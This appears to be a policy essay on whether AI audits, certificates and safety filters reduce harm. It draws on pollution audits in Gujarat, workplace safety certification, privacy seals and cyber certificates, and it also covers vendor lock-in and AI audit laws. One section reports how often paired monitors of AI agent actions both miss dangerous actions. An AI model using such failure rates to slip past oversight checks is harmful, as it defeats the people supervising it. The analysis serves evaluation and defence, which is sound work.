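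The mistakes may have harmed other people. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI models, was reportedly one of thousands affected by the malicious versions. SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits* reports that Mercor faces at least four class actions and that Meta paused its work with the company. According to HR Dive, the plaintiffs are independent contractors who found work through Mercor, and they allege that the breach exposed sensitive personal information. They hadn't chosen LiteLLM, and few of them are likely to have seen its certificates.

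## Audits and certificates in older industries

AI certificates are too new to have a track record, but older kinds of audit and certificate have one. Governments have measured factories' pollution and counted workplace injuries for decades, so researchers can check whether audited or certified companies do less harm than similar companies without audits or certificates. Some studies found large benefits, but one found that companies with a seal of approval tended to be worse than those without one.

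### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for highly polluting factories. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, but the system had safeguards like those people now propose for AI. The state's pollution regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports.

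The regulator, the auditors and the factories all acknowledged that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Many auditors apparently saved money by skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half of the plants and made four changes there:

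1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

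The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of those plants. Auditors had reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had also placed 73% of plants just below the limit, where a reading would comply with the rules and still be believable, when only 19% were in that range.

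Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by 80%, to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported fewer compliant readings at the plants in the new one, so the reform changed how auditors behaved and didn't just replace bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.41). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, reports a 28% reduction.

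This is evidence about outcomes, which is almost entirely missing for AI audits, but it has some weaknesses. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for much of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the estimated effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine because the plants had a history of violations. The improvement was mainly in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

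Plants could reduce their pollution a lot and still break the law. Among plants whose waste water got no further treatment elsewhere, one measure of water pollution averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations, or about 43 milligrams per litre, would leave the average plant at almost five times the limit.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions in pollution, probably because they faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, compared with less than 10% of the time when pollution was less than 50% above the limit. Honest audits seem to have helped because a regulator was ready to act on them.

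The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment also didn't compare audits with no audits, since both groups had to submit them, so the old audits may have done no good.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, though they counted only part of plants' spending on reducing pollution. Gujarat adopted the main reforms statewide in 2015. These included random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the study. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually start colluding with auditors.

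### Does a safety certificate make workplaces safer?

OHSAS 18001 was a management system standard for workplace health and safety, so, like ISO/IEC 42001, it set no limit on how many people could get hurt. The newer ISO 45001 is based on OHSAS 18001.

Certified workplaces may have fewer injuries because safer workplaces are more likely to get certified, or because certification makes workplaces safer. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) found evidence of both in the United States. The study combined certifiers' records with injury data that the government collected from individual workplaces between 1995 and 2016.

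Workplaces that later got certified already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. According to LRQA's *The Future in Focus* (2022), a certifier's podcast about an earlier version of the study, each additional case of injury or illness was associated with 21% lower odds that a workplace would get certified in the next two years.

To estimate the effect of certification itself, Viswanathan and colleagues matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed. They estimated that certification reduced all injuries and illnesses by 20%. For example, if yearly injuries fell from 10 to 7.5 at an uncertified factory, a 20% reduction would mean they fell from 10 to 6 at its certified match.

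This method removes differences that stay the same over time but can't remove every kind of selection. A new director who cares about safety might replace dangerous machines and apply for a certificate in the same year. Injuries would then fall after certification even if the certificate had no effect.

A Danish study, *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024), reached a different conclusion. It compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 similar uncertified ones. The risk of a severe accident was 14% lower at the certified workplaces two years before certification and 15% lower three years after. If certification had cut that risk by a fifth, as the American study found for injuries in general, the gap should have grown to about 31%. The Danish study also found no fall in reportable accidents overall.

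Selection may not explain all of the early advantage. As Dyreborg and colleagues point out, some workplaces might have improved while preparing for the audit, although two years is a long time to prepare. Any such improvement would be a real benefit of certification that their comparison missed.

The two countries may also differ in what certification adds. Danish law already requires companies with at least 35 employees to have a health and safety committee. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters* (Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues, 2022) reports that certified Danish workplaces were exempt from a visit by the labour inspectorate. If inspections prevent accidents, certification could show a benefit only if it prevented more accidents than the missed visit would have.

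Madsen and colleagues surveyed Danish workplaces about what they did to prevent harm. On average, certified workplaces reported better management processes and more practical measures, such as reducing physical risks, than uncertified ones. But one small group of certified workplaces reported much less effort than uncertified workplaces, and another reported plenty of processes but few practical measures. The researchers suggest that the second group may be "window dressing". A customer could not tell either group from other certified workplaces by looking at the certificate.

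The wider evidence is mixed too. Madsen and colleagues cite a study of 149 certified companies in which accident rates fell, and a large Spanish study in which certified organisations did no better than others. LRQA's guest, who chaired the international committee for such standards, mentions two Spanish studies in which companies that sought certification initially had more accidents than the rest. The companies that seek certification therefore aren't always the safer ones, and a buyer in one country can't rely on a result from another.

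Certifiers have been less careful with this evidence. In *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*, BSI tells potential customers that the American research could "conclusively prove" the benefits of a safety standard, although by its own account the study focused on only about 300 certified workplaces.

Safety results for quality certificates are weaker still. Levine and Toffel (2008), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Companies that adopted ISO 9001, a quality management standard, were far less likely to go out of business, and the survivors' sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

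Given those results, a certificate could be a good investment for the company but do little to protect anyone else. The results also have a selection problem, because a company that expects to grow has more reason to pay for certification. The matching accounts only for differences the researchers could observe.

ISO 14001, the environmental standard, also relies on outside auditors. Duflo and colleagues list it among the third-party audit systems with the same conflict of interest they found in Gujarat. But their experiment tested auditors who measure pollution, while ISO 14001 auditors examine management systems, so the results don't show how well ISO 14001 works.

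### A privacy seal that was a bad sign

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a non-profit that certified their privacy practices. TRUSTe got its income from the companies it certified. eWeek, a technology news site, wrote that TRUSTe had long had a reputation for not enforcing its standards aggressively.

Benjamin Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* compared more than 500,000 popular websites against safety ratings from SiteAdvisor. It found that 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without one. The gap remained after accounting for a site's popularity and, roughly, its type. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

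Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* attributes the figures above to *adverse selection*, meaning that the worst sites were the keenest to get certified. A seal adds little for a well-known bookshop that customers already trust, but much more for a site that plans to misuse people's email addresses, which can easily get one from a lax certifier. The figures imply that an untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to hold a seal.

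Almost 95% of certified sites were still fine, but the seal, which was meant to reassure visitors, should have made them slightly more suspicious.

TRUSTe (2006) replied that its process was rigorous, since 12% of applicants failed and every certified site first had to change its policies, practices or website. Both sides' figures could be right. If 1,000 sites applied, TRUSTe would reject 120 and certify 880, of which about 48 would be untrustworthy at the rate Edelman found. TRUSTe may even have improved many of the sites it certified, but a comparison at one point in time can't show whether they changed.

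TRUSTe also said that two of the sites Edelman had criticised by name no longer held certificates. Edelman (2006) acknowledged this, but withdrawing a seal doesn't help people who have already relied on it.

Adverse selection isn't inevitable. Edelman contrasts TRUSTe with BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements. Buyers of AI products could make the same kind of comparison by testing a few hundred certified and uncertified chatbots on the same harmful requests. If the certified ones did worse, the certificate would be attracting vendors with less safe products.

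### Cyber security certificates and insurance claims

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organisations' basic defences against common online attacks. To mark its tenth anniversary in 2024, a minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. The minister also said "we can now prove" that the scheme improves security, according to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*.

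The insurance figure doesn't prove that, because certified organisations are unusual. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that about 31,000 organisations held a certificate, out of more than five million that could have. An organisation in that top 1% probably also has someone who installs updates and makes backups. To see how much this matters, imagine that 1% of uncertified organisations claim each year, which would mean that 0.08% of certified ones do:

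| Share of certified organisations that would have claimed without the certificate | Reduction due to the certificate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 0.2% | 60% |
| 0.08% | None |

The insurance may also distort the comparison. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) notes that many certification providers include insurance, often for free. Companies that buy their own policies may do so because they have valuable data or a history of attacks, and companies that got a policy free with a certificate may forget they have it. If the government's figure includes the free policies, both differences would reduce claims by certified companies even if certification prevented no attacks.

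The government published Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) on the same day as the speech. The survey results that CyberSmart highlights are opinions. For example, 69% of respondents thought certification had made them more competitive, and 80% agreed that it could reduce the cost of a common attack. CyberSmart also mentions an earlier official figure of 80% fewer claims, which has the same selection problem as the newer one.

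*Cyber Essentials FAQs*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a more persuasive example. A large wealth management company asked its more than 2,800 partner businesses to get the scheme's higher-level certificate, and security incidents fell by around 80%. The push for certification came from the company rather than the individual partners, so self-selection is less of a problem. But the summary mentions no comparison group, and the company may have made the request after an unusually bad year or tightened its security in other ways at the same time.

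The government could get much better evidence by offering free certification to a random half of a group of small companies and comparing the two halves' claims. If 1% of uncertified companies filed a claim each year and certification halved that rate, about 4,700 companies in each half would be enough to detect the difference, provided nearly all the companies accepted the offer.

Some of the evidence for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, does not show whether certification reduces harm. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 announcements by companies that had met the standard and found that their share prices tended to rise. Investors might have expected fewer breaches or more contracts, but the study measured neither.

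PECB's *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014-2015* covers actual breaches, but it is weak evidence that certification prevents them. If 5% of large companies were certified and certification made no difference, a list of the 20 largest breaches would still include no certified company about 36% of the time. PECB is also in the certification business. A useful study of ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 would compare the number of breaches at certified companies and similar uncertified ones, before and after certification.

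### Four conditions

The Gujarat reform changed who picked and paid the auditor, and it added rechecks. It also helped that instruments could already measure the pollution and the regulator could already impose severe penalties. The table compares the other schemes on these four conditions.

| Scheme | Who picks and pays the auditor | Is the outcome measurable? | Who rechecks the result | What failure costs |
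|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | Yes | Almost nobody | Possible closure, but only if the auditor reports the truth |
| Gujarat, new system | Chance picks, a central fund pays | Yes | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Possible closure for the plant, lower pay for a poor auditor |
| OHSAS 18001 | The employer | Yes, from injury records | Researchers, years later | The certificate |
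| TRUSTe | The website | Partly, by testing sites | One researcher | The seal |
| Cyber Essentials | The applicant | Partly, from insurance claims | Insurers, indirectly | The certificate |
| Most AI certificates | The vendor | Sometimes | Occasional outsiders | The certificate, and perhaps some customers |

AI assurance usually fails the condition on payment, which would be the simplest one to fix. A regulator or an industry fund could assign auditors at random, as Gujarat's software now does. This would only help if there were enough qualified auditors to choose from.

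Outcomes are easier to measure for some AI products than for others. An auditor can count how many Black and white applicants a hiring tool recommends, or how many sepsis cases a warning system misses, so certificates for these products could work much as the Gujarat audits do. It is hard to count the people a chatbot has made more isolated, so for products like this an auditor has to rely on test scores.

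Rechecking is rare in AI, but it could be cheaper than in Gujarat, where a team had to travel to the factory and take samples. Anyone with an ordinary account can repeat a fifth of an auditor's test questions in an afternoon. The Reuters reporters did much the same when they checked xAI's limits on Grok. An AI agent inside a bank's private systems would be harder to recheck, because the bank would have to grant access.

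AI auditing is weakest on penalties for failure. If New York assigned auditors of hiring software at random, as Gujarat did for its pollution audits, and changed nothing else, the audits would probably become more honest. But because they have no pass mark, employers could publish a terrible result and carry on as before. In Gujarat, the plants that expected only mild penalties hardly cut their pollution, even though their auditors had started reporting truthfully.

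### AI products change faster than factories

Vendors could object that these lessons come from industries that barely change between audits. In Gujarat, the typical recheck took place ten days after the audit, when the factory still had the same boilers and made the same cloth. A chatbot vendor can replace its model or adjust its filter in that time. If the second result differs from the first, the auditor may have been careless or the product may have changed.

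However, a software vendor, unlike a factory, can keep an exact copy of the version that the auditor tested. A rechecker could then test both the saved copy and the version on sale. If the saved copy gave a different result from the original audit, beyond what randomness in the model's answers could explain, that would point to a bad audit. A difference between the two versions would show that the product had changed. A rechecker can't retest the same smoke from a factory, and Duflo and colleagues had to accept that pollution varies from day to day. Plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day.

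The objection is stronger against long studies of certificates. The American research on OHSAS 18001 used 22 years of injury data, and ISO 45001 had replaced that standard by the time the study came out. The two standards are similar, but LRQA's guest said nobody had yet shown that the new one reduces injuries. An AI model may be on sale for only a few months, so a study of that length would describe products that nobody uses any more.

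Researchers can partly avoid this by studying the certificate instead of the product. If a certificate requires vendors to investigate every serious complaint within a week, that rule can stay the same through 15 versions of a chatbot, so researchers can compare complaints at certified and uncertified vendors throughout.

Rapid change also makes rotating auditors expensive, because each new one has to learn how the system works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive, as in financial auditing. An auditor who stayed with an AI vendor for three years would see many versions of its product and might spot a safeguard that had got worse. The vendor would also have three years to win the auditor over, so the rechecks would matter even more than they did in Gujarat.

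## The effects of depending on one vendor

Leaving a vendor of safety tools can cost a company so much that it stays even when better tools are available. Economists call this *vendor lock-in*. Lock-in could lead to harm if the company keeps a filter that misses dangerous messages, or if the vendor withdraws a good one.

### Why filters are hard to replace

Some filters come as part of a cloud service. Microsoft's built-in guardrails cover the models that its Azure cloud sells, but they cover only AI agents that the customer built in Microsoft's own agent service. Microsoft also stores the guardrails' settings in Azure. A bank that moves its chatbot to another cloud therefore has to connect a new filter and set it up again.

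The new filter may not screen for the same things. *Lost in Localization* (2025) compared 11 guardrails by matching their categories to a common scheme. The table shows part of that mapping.

| Content | Microsoft | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | Hate | Insults | Harassment | Harassment |
| Self-harm | Self-harm | No match | No match | Self-harm |
| Misconduct | Violence, in part | Misconduct | Dangerous content | Illicit |

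A company that moved from Microsoft's filter to Amazon's by matching category names would lose its self-harm category unless it built a substitute.

A threshold chosen for one vendor's filter can't be reused with another's either. Microsoft's filter returns a severity level, while OpenAI's returns a score between 0 and 1. Even if both vendors used scores, 0.6 from one wouldn't mean the same as 0.6 from the other. To choose a new threshold, the bank would have to label a sample of its own messages. Labeling 5,000 messages at a minute each would take about 83 hours.

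Governance dashboards also make it harder for the bank to switch vendors because they hold years of alerts and decisions. The bank may be able to export these records as a spreadsheet, but an old alert is hard to interpret without knowing which filter version and threshold produced it.

### The closure of Perspective API

Perspective API is a free Google service that scores how toxic a comment is. Jigsaw (2021), the Google unit that runs it, said the API was processing 500 million requests a day. The service's last day will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says demand for standalone tools of this kind has fallen, and it isn't offering customers direct help with moving to another.

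The New York Times and Vox Media built Perspective into their comment systems. Researchers also relied on it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identified 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 140 used it as a measuring instrument: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data.

These users had trouble even while the service was running, because Jigsaw retrained the model without always telling them. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored about 99,000 prompts that Perspective had first scored by 2020. Perspective rated 11,676 of them toxic the second time, down from 21,744, which is a drop of 46%, although the paper's text gives 49%.

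They also rescored the output of 37 models on HELM, a public benchmark that was then about six months old. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place for toxicity, where first is the least toxic. Anyone who chose a model from the original ranking would have been comparing scores from different versions of Perspective.

The newer version may well have been more accurate. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, so some of the drop could come from correcting such mistakes. But a publisher that held back every comment scoring above 0.5 would have started letting many more through without changing anything itself, and might not have known why.

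No single product replaces Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues considered the main candidates:

- Detoxify is free and open, but its developers trained it on Jigsaw's data. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18.
- OpenAI's filter is also free, but customers would again depend on a company that can change or close it.
- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are models that users can download and keep. Users can also write their own definition of harmful content, but they often don't record which version of the definition they used.

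According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available classifier both has a clear definition of what it measures and lets users repeat a measurement with the same version. They set out ten requirements for a successor. The five technical requirements are fixed versions, a clear definition, attention to context, scores that reflect disagreement between people, and separate results for each language. The five governance requirements are independence from vendors, openness, a say for affected communities, outside audits, and funding from several institutions.

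For now, they recommend saving Perspective's scores before it closes, and they have released scores for 5.9 million texts. They also want Jigsaw to publish its old models and its instructions to annotators. Meta transferred Dynabench, a benchmarking platform, to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022, so a handover is possible. But they don't estimate what a successor would cost, and someone would still have to pay to update an open filter as slang changes.

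### When two filters miss the same messages

A second filter could protect a deployer from the first one's mistakes. If each misses 10% of harmful messages and their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. If they fail on exactly the same messages, adding the second filter achieves nothing and 10% still get through. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that covers the cases in between:

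share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two filters' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each filter misses 10% of harmful messages, the share that gets past both is 1% plus ρ times 9%. With a correlation of 0.4, that share would be 4.6%.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for tools that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. The test included 560 actions the tools should have blocked.

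| Pair of checks | Each misses | Both would miss if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| An AI model and a set of fixed rules | 10.5% and 13.4% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The fixed rules search for patterns in the text, so they tend to fail on different actions than the models do. But they missed 53% of dangerous actions on a set of cloud and infrastructure tasks they weren't written for, and Yang didn't test attackers who adapt to the rules.

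Both AI models in the first row came from Anthropic, but buying from different vendors may not help much. Yang found no clear advantage in pairing models from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing different families of open models reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly with another way of reading the models' judgements.

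Models from different vendors can also behave almost identically. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. One model from Google and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models tended to share more errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

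Adding more models brings diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

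A deployer with several filters can block a message if any of them flags it, rather than taking a vote. A harmful message then gets through only when every filter misses it, and how often that happens depends on the subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 17 models all failed on the same 5.2% of problems in a maths benchmark, but that each of 130 science questions was solved by at least one model in a larger group. Blocking on any flag also increases false alarms. If two filters each wrongly flag 5% of harmless messages, and these errors are independent, together they wrongly flag almost 10%.

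Most of this evidence comes from exam questions and similar tasks, so its figures may not hold for content filters. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three guardrails directly and found that MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard made similar decisions, while Llama Guard differed more. But two filters can agree because both are right, so to find out what a second filter would add, a deployer should run both on harmful messages that people have labelled and count how many get past both.

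### Why buyers struggle to check a tool

A filter's mistakes are harder to diagnose when the customer can't see its scores. Kang and colleagues had to leave out one standard measure of accuracy because some filters, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, don't return explicit scores. If a threat gets through, the customer can't tell whether its score was close to the threshold for blocking or far from it. A small change to the threshold might fix the first problem but not the second.

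Updates can make even a careful test out of date. OpenAI says it plans to upgrade the model behind its moderation service continuously, and that customers who rely on its scores may need to recalibrate. Customers may also get a different version from the one they request. Yang requested one Claude model and received an older one in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was a field that recorded which model had answered.

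Pozzobon and colleagues suggest regularly rescoring a fixed set of benchmark texts. A deployer could do this each week with the same few hundred messages. If the scores changed, it would know to retest the filter before customers noticed a difference.

Outside researchers could do some of this work for buyers, but in their earlier audit, Hartmann and colleagues found little research on cloud moderation services other than Perspective and OpenAI's. Terms of service may discourage such research. For example, testing a self-harm filter means sending messages about self-harm, which can look like misuse and get the tester's account suspended.

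In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies promise not to take legal action against researchers who test their systems in good faith and disclose problems responsibly, and not to suspend those researchers' accounts.

Protecting researchers remains largely voluntary for companies. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for this kind of research, partly because it thought the main obstacles were outside copyright law, such as companies' control of accounts. HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026, but it protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it.

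### The case for buying everything from one vendor

A filter that comes with the model protects companies that would never have bought one. Microsoft's guardrail, for example, is on by default, and only customers that Microsoft has approved can turn off its main categories. Suppose 100 small companies receive equal numbers of harmful messages. If 60 buy a separate filter that catches 90% and the others buy nothing, the filters catch 54% of all the harmful messages. A built-in filter that catches 70% would catch more because all 100 companies would have it.

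One vendor can also fix a flaw for all its customers at once. If each customer keeps its own copy of a filter, as some researchers would prefer, some customers will go on using a faulty version for months. Vendors could partly accommodate these researchers by announcing updates and running the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks so customers can compare them.

A vendor may also notice attacks that no single customer could recognise. Microsoft both filters its OpenAI service and monitors it for signs of misuse. If an attacker tries the same trick once on each of 50 companies, each company sees one odd message, but the vendor could see all 50. However, if the trick works on one company, it may work on the other 49.

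Customers can also overestimate how many layers of protection they have. In Microsoft's system, an agent's guardrail replaces the guardrail on the underlying model, so a customer that sets a strict filter on the model and a loose one on the agent gets only the loose one.

### Cost or harm?

Regulators have mostly treated lock-in as a competition problem. In July 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded an inquiry into cloud services, finding that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30–40% of British customers' spending on cloud infrastructure and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. It partly blamed technical barriers and charges for moving data, and recommended considering an investigation that could lead to binding rules for both companies.

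The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets cloud customers leave with no more than two months' notice and normally requires the provider to complete the move within 30 days. Providers must let customers take their data with them and, from January 12, 2027, may not charge for switching. These rules should help a bank move its audit records to another platform, but they help less when it changes filters, because an exported setting of "medium" doesn't specify what the new filter should block.

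No study appears to have shown that locked-in customers suffered more harm than those who could leave their vendor. The closest evidence concerns Perspective, which gave an abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Researchers kept using it after its faults were known, partly because earlier studies had used it. Dependence therefore probably prolonged some bad measurements and may have put the same errors into language models' training data, but nobody has counted how many people this affected.

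Perspective's closure gives researchers an unusual chance to test whether depending on one vendor can harm readers. They could collect comments this month from publishers that still use Perspective and from similar publishers that use something else, then collect more in February. People who didn't know where the comments came from would label the abusive ones. If abuse rose only at the publishers that lost Perspective, that would be good evidence of harm.

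## Surveys of firms and the rules that reward certificates

Firms have reasons other than preventing harm to buy safety products, and the law creates some of those reasons. A certificate may help a vendor win a contract, and a written risk programme may help a deployer in court.

### What surveys of firms can show

Surveys can show why firms buy assurance, but respondents usually know their own motives better than the effects of assurance. Most respondents to the British government's evaluation of Cyber Essentials thought certification had made them more competitive, which they could judge from contracts won and lost. Those who agreed that it could reduce the cost of a common attack had less evidence, since a company can agree with that statement without ever having suffered an attack.

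Surveys are more useful when they ask what firms do. The Danish survey of workplace safety asked about practical measures as well as management processes, so it was able to find certified workplaces with many processes but few measures. A similar survey of AI companies could ask when an audit last delayed a launch and what the company changed before launching.

Governments also promote assurance for commercial reasons. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology forecasts that the British assurance market could grow by about 30% a year, to £18.8 billion by 2035, if the country removes barriers to adopting AI. The department's minister presented assurance as a way to give firms the confidence to invest in AI. The market could grow that fast even if the products prevented no harm.

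A consultancy that sells governance services might report that its customers have fewer incidents. Suppose it asks 1,000 managers, "Did your company have an AI incident in the past year?" Of those with a governance programme, 20% say yes, compared with 30% of the rest. The programmes may have prevented a third of the incidents. But the managers who answered probably run the programmes themselves, which gives them a reason to call a borderline case a "near miss". If the true rate were 30% in both groups, and a third of the affected managers with programmes called their incidents near misses, the survey would produce the same figures.

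A larger sample wouldn't fix this problem. The consultancy would have to define an incident, for example as any error that led to a refund or an injury, and check some of the answers against refund or injury records. Even then, careful companies might be more likely to have a programme, which could explain a difference in incidents.

### A defence for following a framework

Some laws protect companies that follow a recognised framework. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a company a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if it has a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a framework such as NIST's. The defence depends on the programme, so a company can use it even after a serious breach.

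Liability under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, depends more on what a company finds. Companies have a reason to look for problems because they can avoid liability by discovering their own violations, for example through testing or, if they substantially follow NIST's AI risk framework, through an internal review. NIST wrote the framework as voluntary guidance, but state lawmakers are using it as a baseline for binding standards, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

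A legal defence can also weaken the incentive to fix a product. Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of causing harm that would cost it $1 million in court, so its expected cost is $100,000. A $40,000 repair would halve the risk and save $50,000, so the company pays for it. Now suppose a framework gives the company a defence that succeeds 80% of the time. Its expected cost falls to $20,000 and the repair would save only $10,000, so the company doesn't make the repair.

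The framework would still reduce harm if following it led the company to find faults that it could fix for less than that, or that it would otherwise have missed. Lawmakers could preserve more of the incentive by making the defence depend on fixing known faults, or by letting it reduce damages instead of removing them. They could test such laws by comparing breach rates in states with and without them, though companies that operate nationally would blur the comparison.

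### Self-assessment in Europe

The European Union's AI Act covers *high-risk* uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, but lets vendors assess most of these systems themselves. The vendor checks its system, technical documents and quality management against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which signals that a product meets European rules. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, and AI inside products such as medical devices generally goes through the checks that already apply to those products.

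A vendor of hiring software could sell it in Europe without an outside audit, while an employer in New York might need one every year. But the European rules also require human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy, and vendors must monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. If regulators use those reports, Europe's self-assessment might help applicants more than New York's outside audit, which has no pass mark.

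Nobody can test that yet. A 2026 amendment, reported in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for most listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives researchers a year to record how hiring tools treat applicants before the rules apply, which nobody seems to have done in New York.

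### Laws on audits of frontier developers

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how the state implements this law will affect AI governance elsewhere. Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires an independent audit every year and sets rules on access, record-keeping and publishing results.

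Two other states have focused first on AI auditors. California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. A companion law, SB 813, calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for the auditors. Virginia's HB 797 calls for a commission to recommend a licensing law, which legislators could consider in early 2027. This account comes from the Transparency Coalition, which advised on the Illinois bill and testified on the California ones.

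California's register should make it easier to identify auditors, but it doesn't list their audits, so it won't show when a developer has paid for an audit and hidden the result, as some employers did in New York. The publication rules in Illinois address that problem more directly.

Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June, is a more detailed federal proposal. It would have a federal center license *independent verification organisations*, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, review their findings and revoke the licences of those that broke the rules. The center could also refer developers to the Attorney General. Violating the draft's transparency duties could cost up to $1 million a day, or up to $365 million over a year, which is nearly three quarters of the yearly revenue of the smallest company the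 draft counts as a "large frontier developer".

| Rule | Who checks | What they check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas AI law | The company | Its own violations | In force, as an optional defence |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses | The vendor | Its system and quality management | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | An outside auditor | The developer's safety protocols and legal compliance | Enacted in 2026 |
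| Federal draft | A licensed auditor | Legal compliance and protection against catastrophe | Discussion draft |
| White House accord | An external auditor or evaluator | Whether safety controls work | Voluntary |

Under the federal draft, auditors would check a developer's paperwork and also judge whether its safeguards are good enough. Safeguards would be good enough if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in specified ways such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

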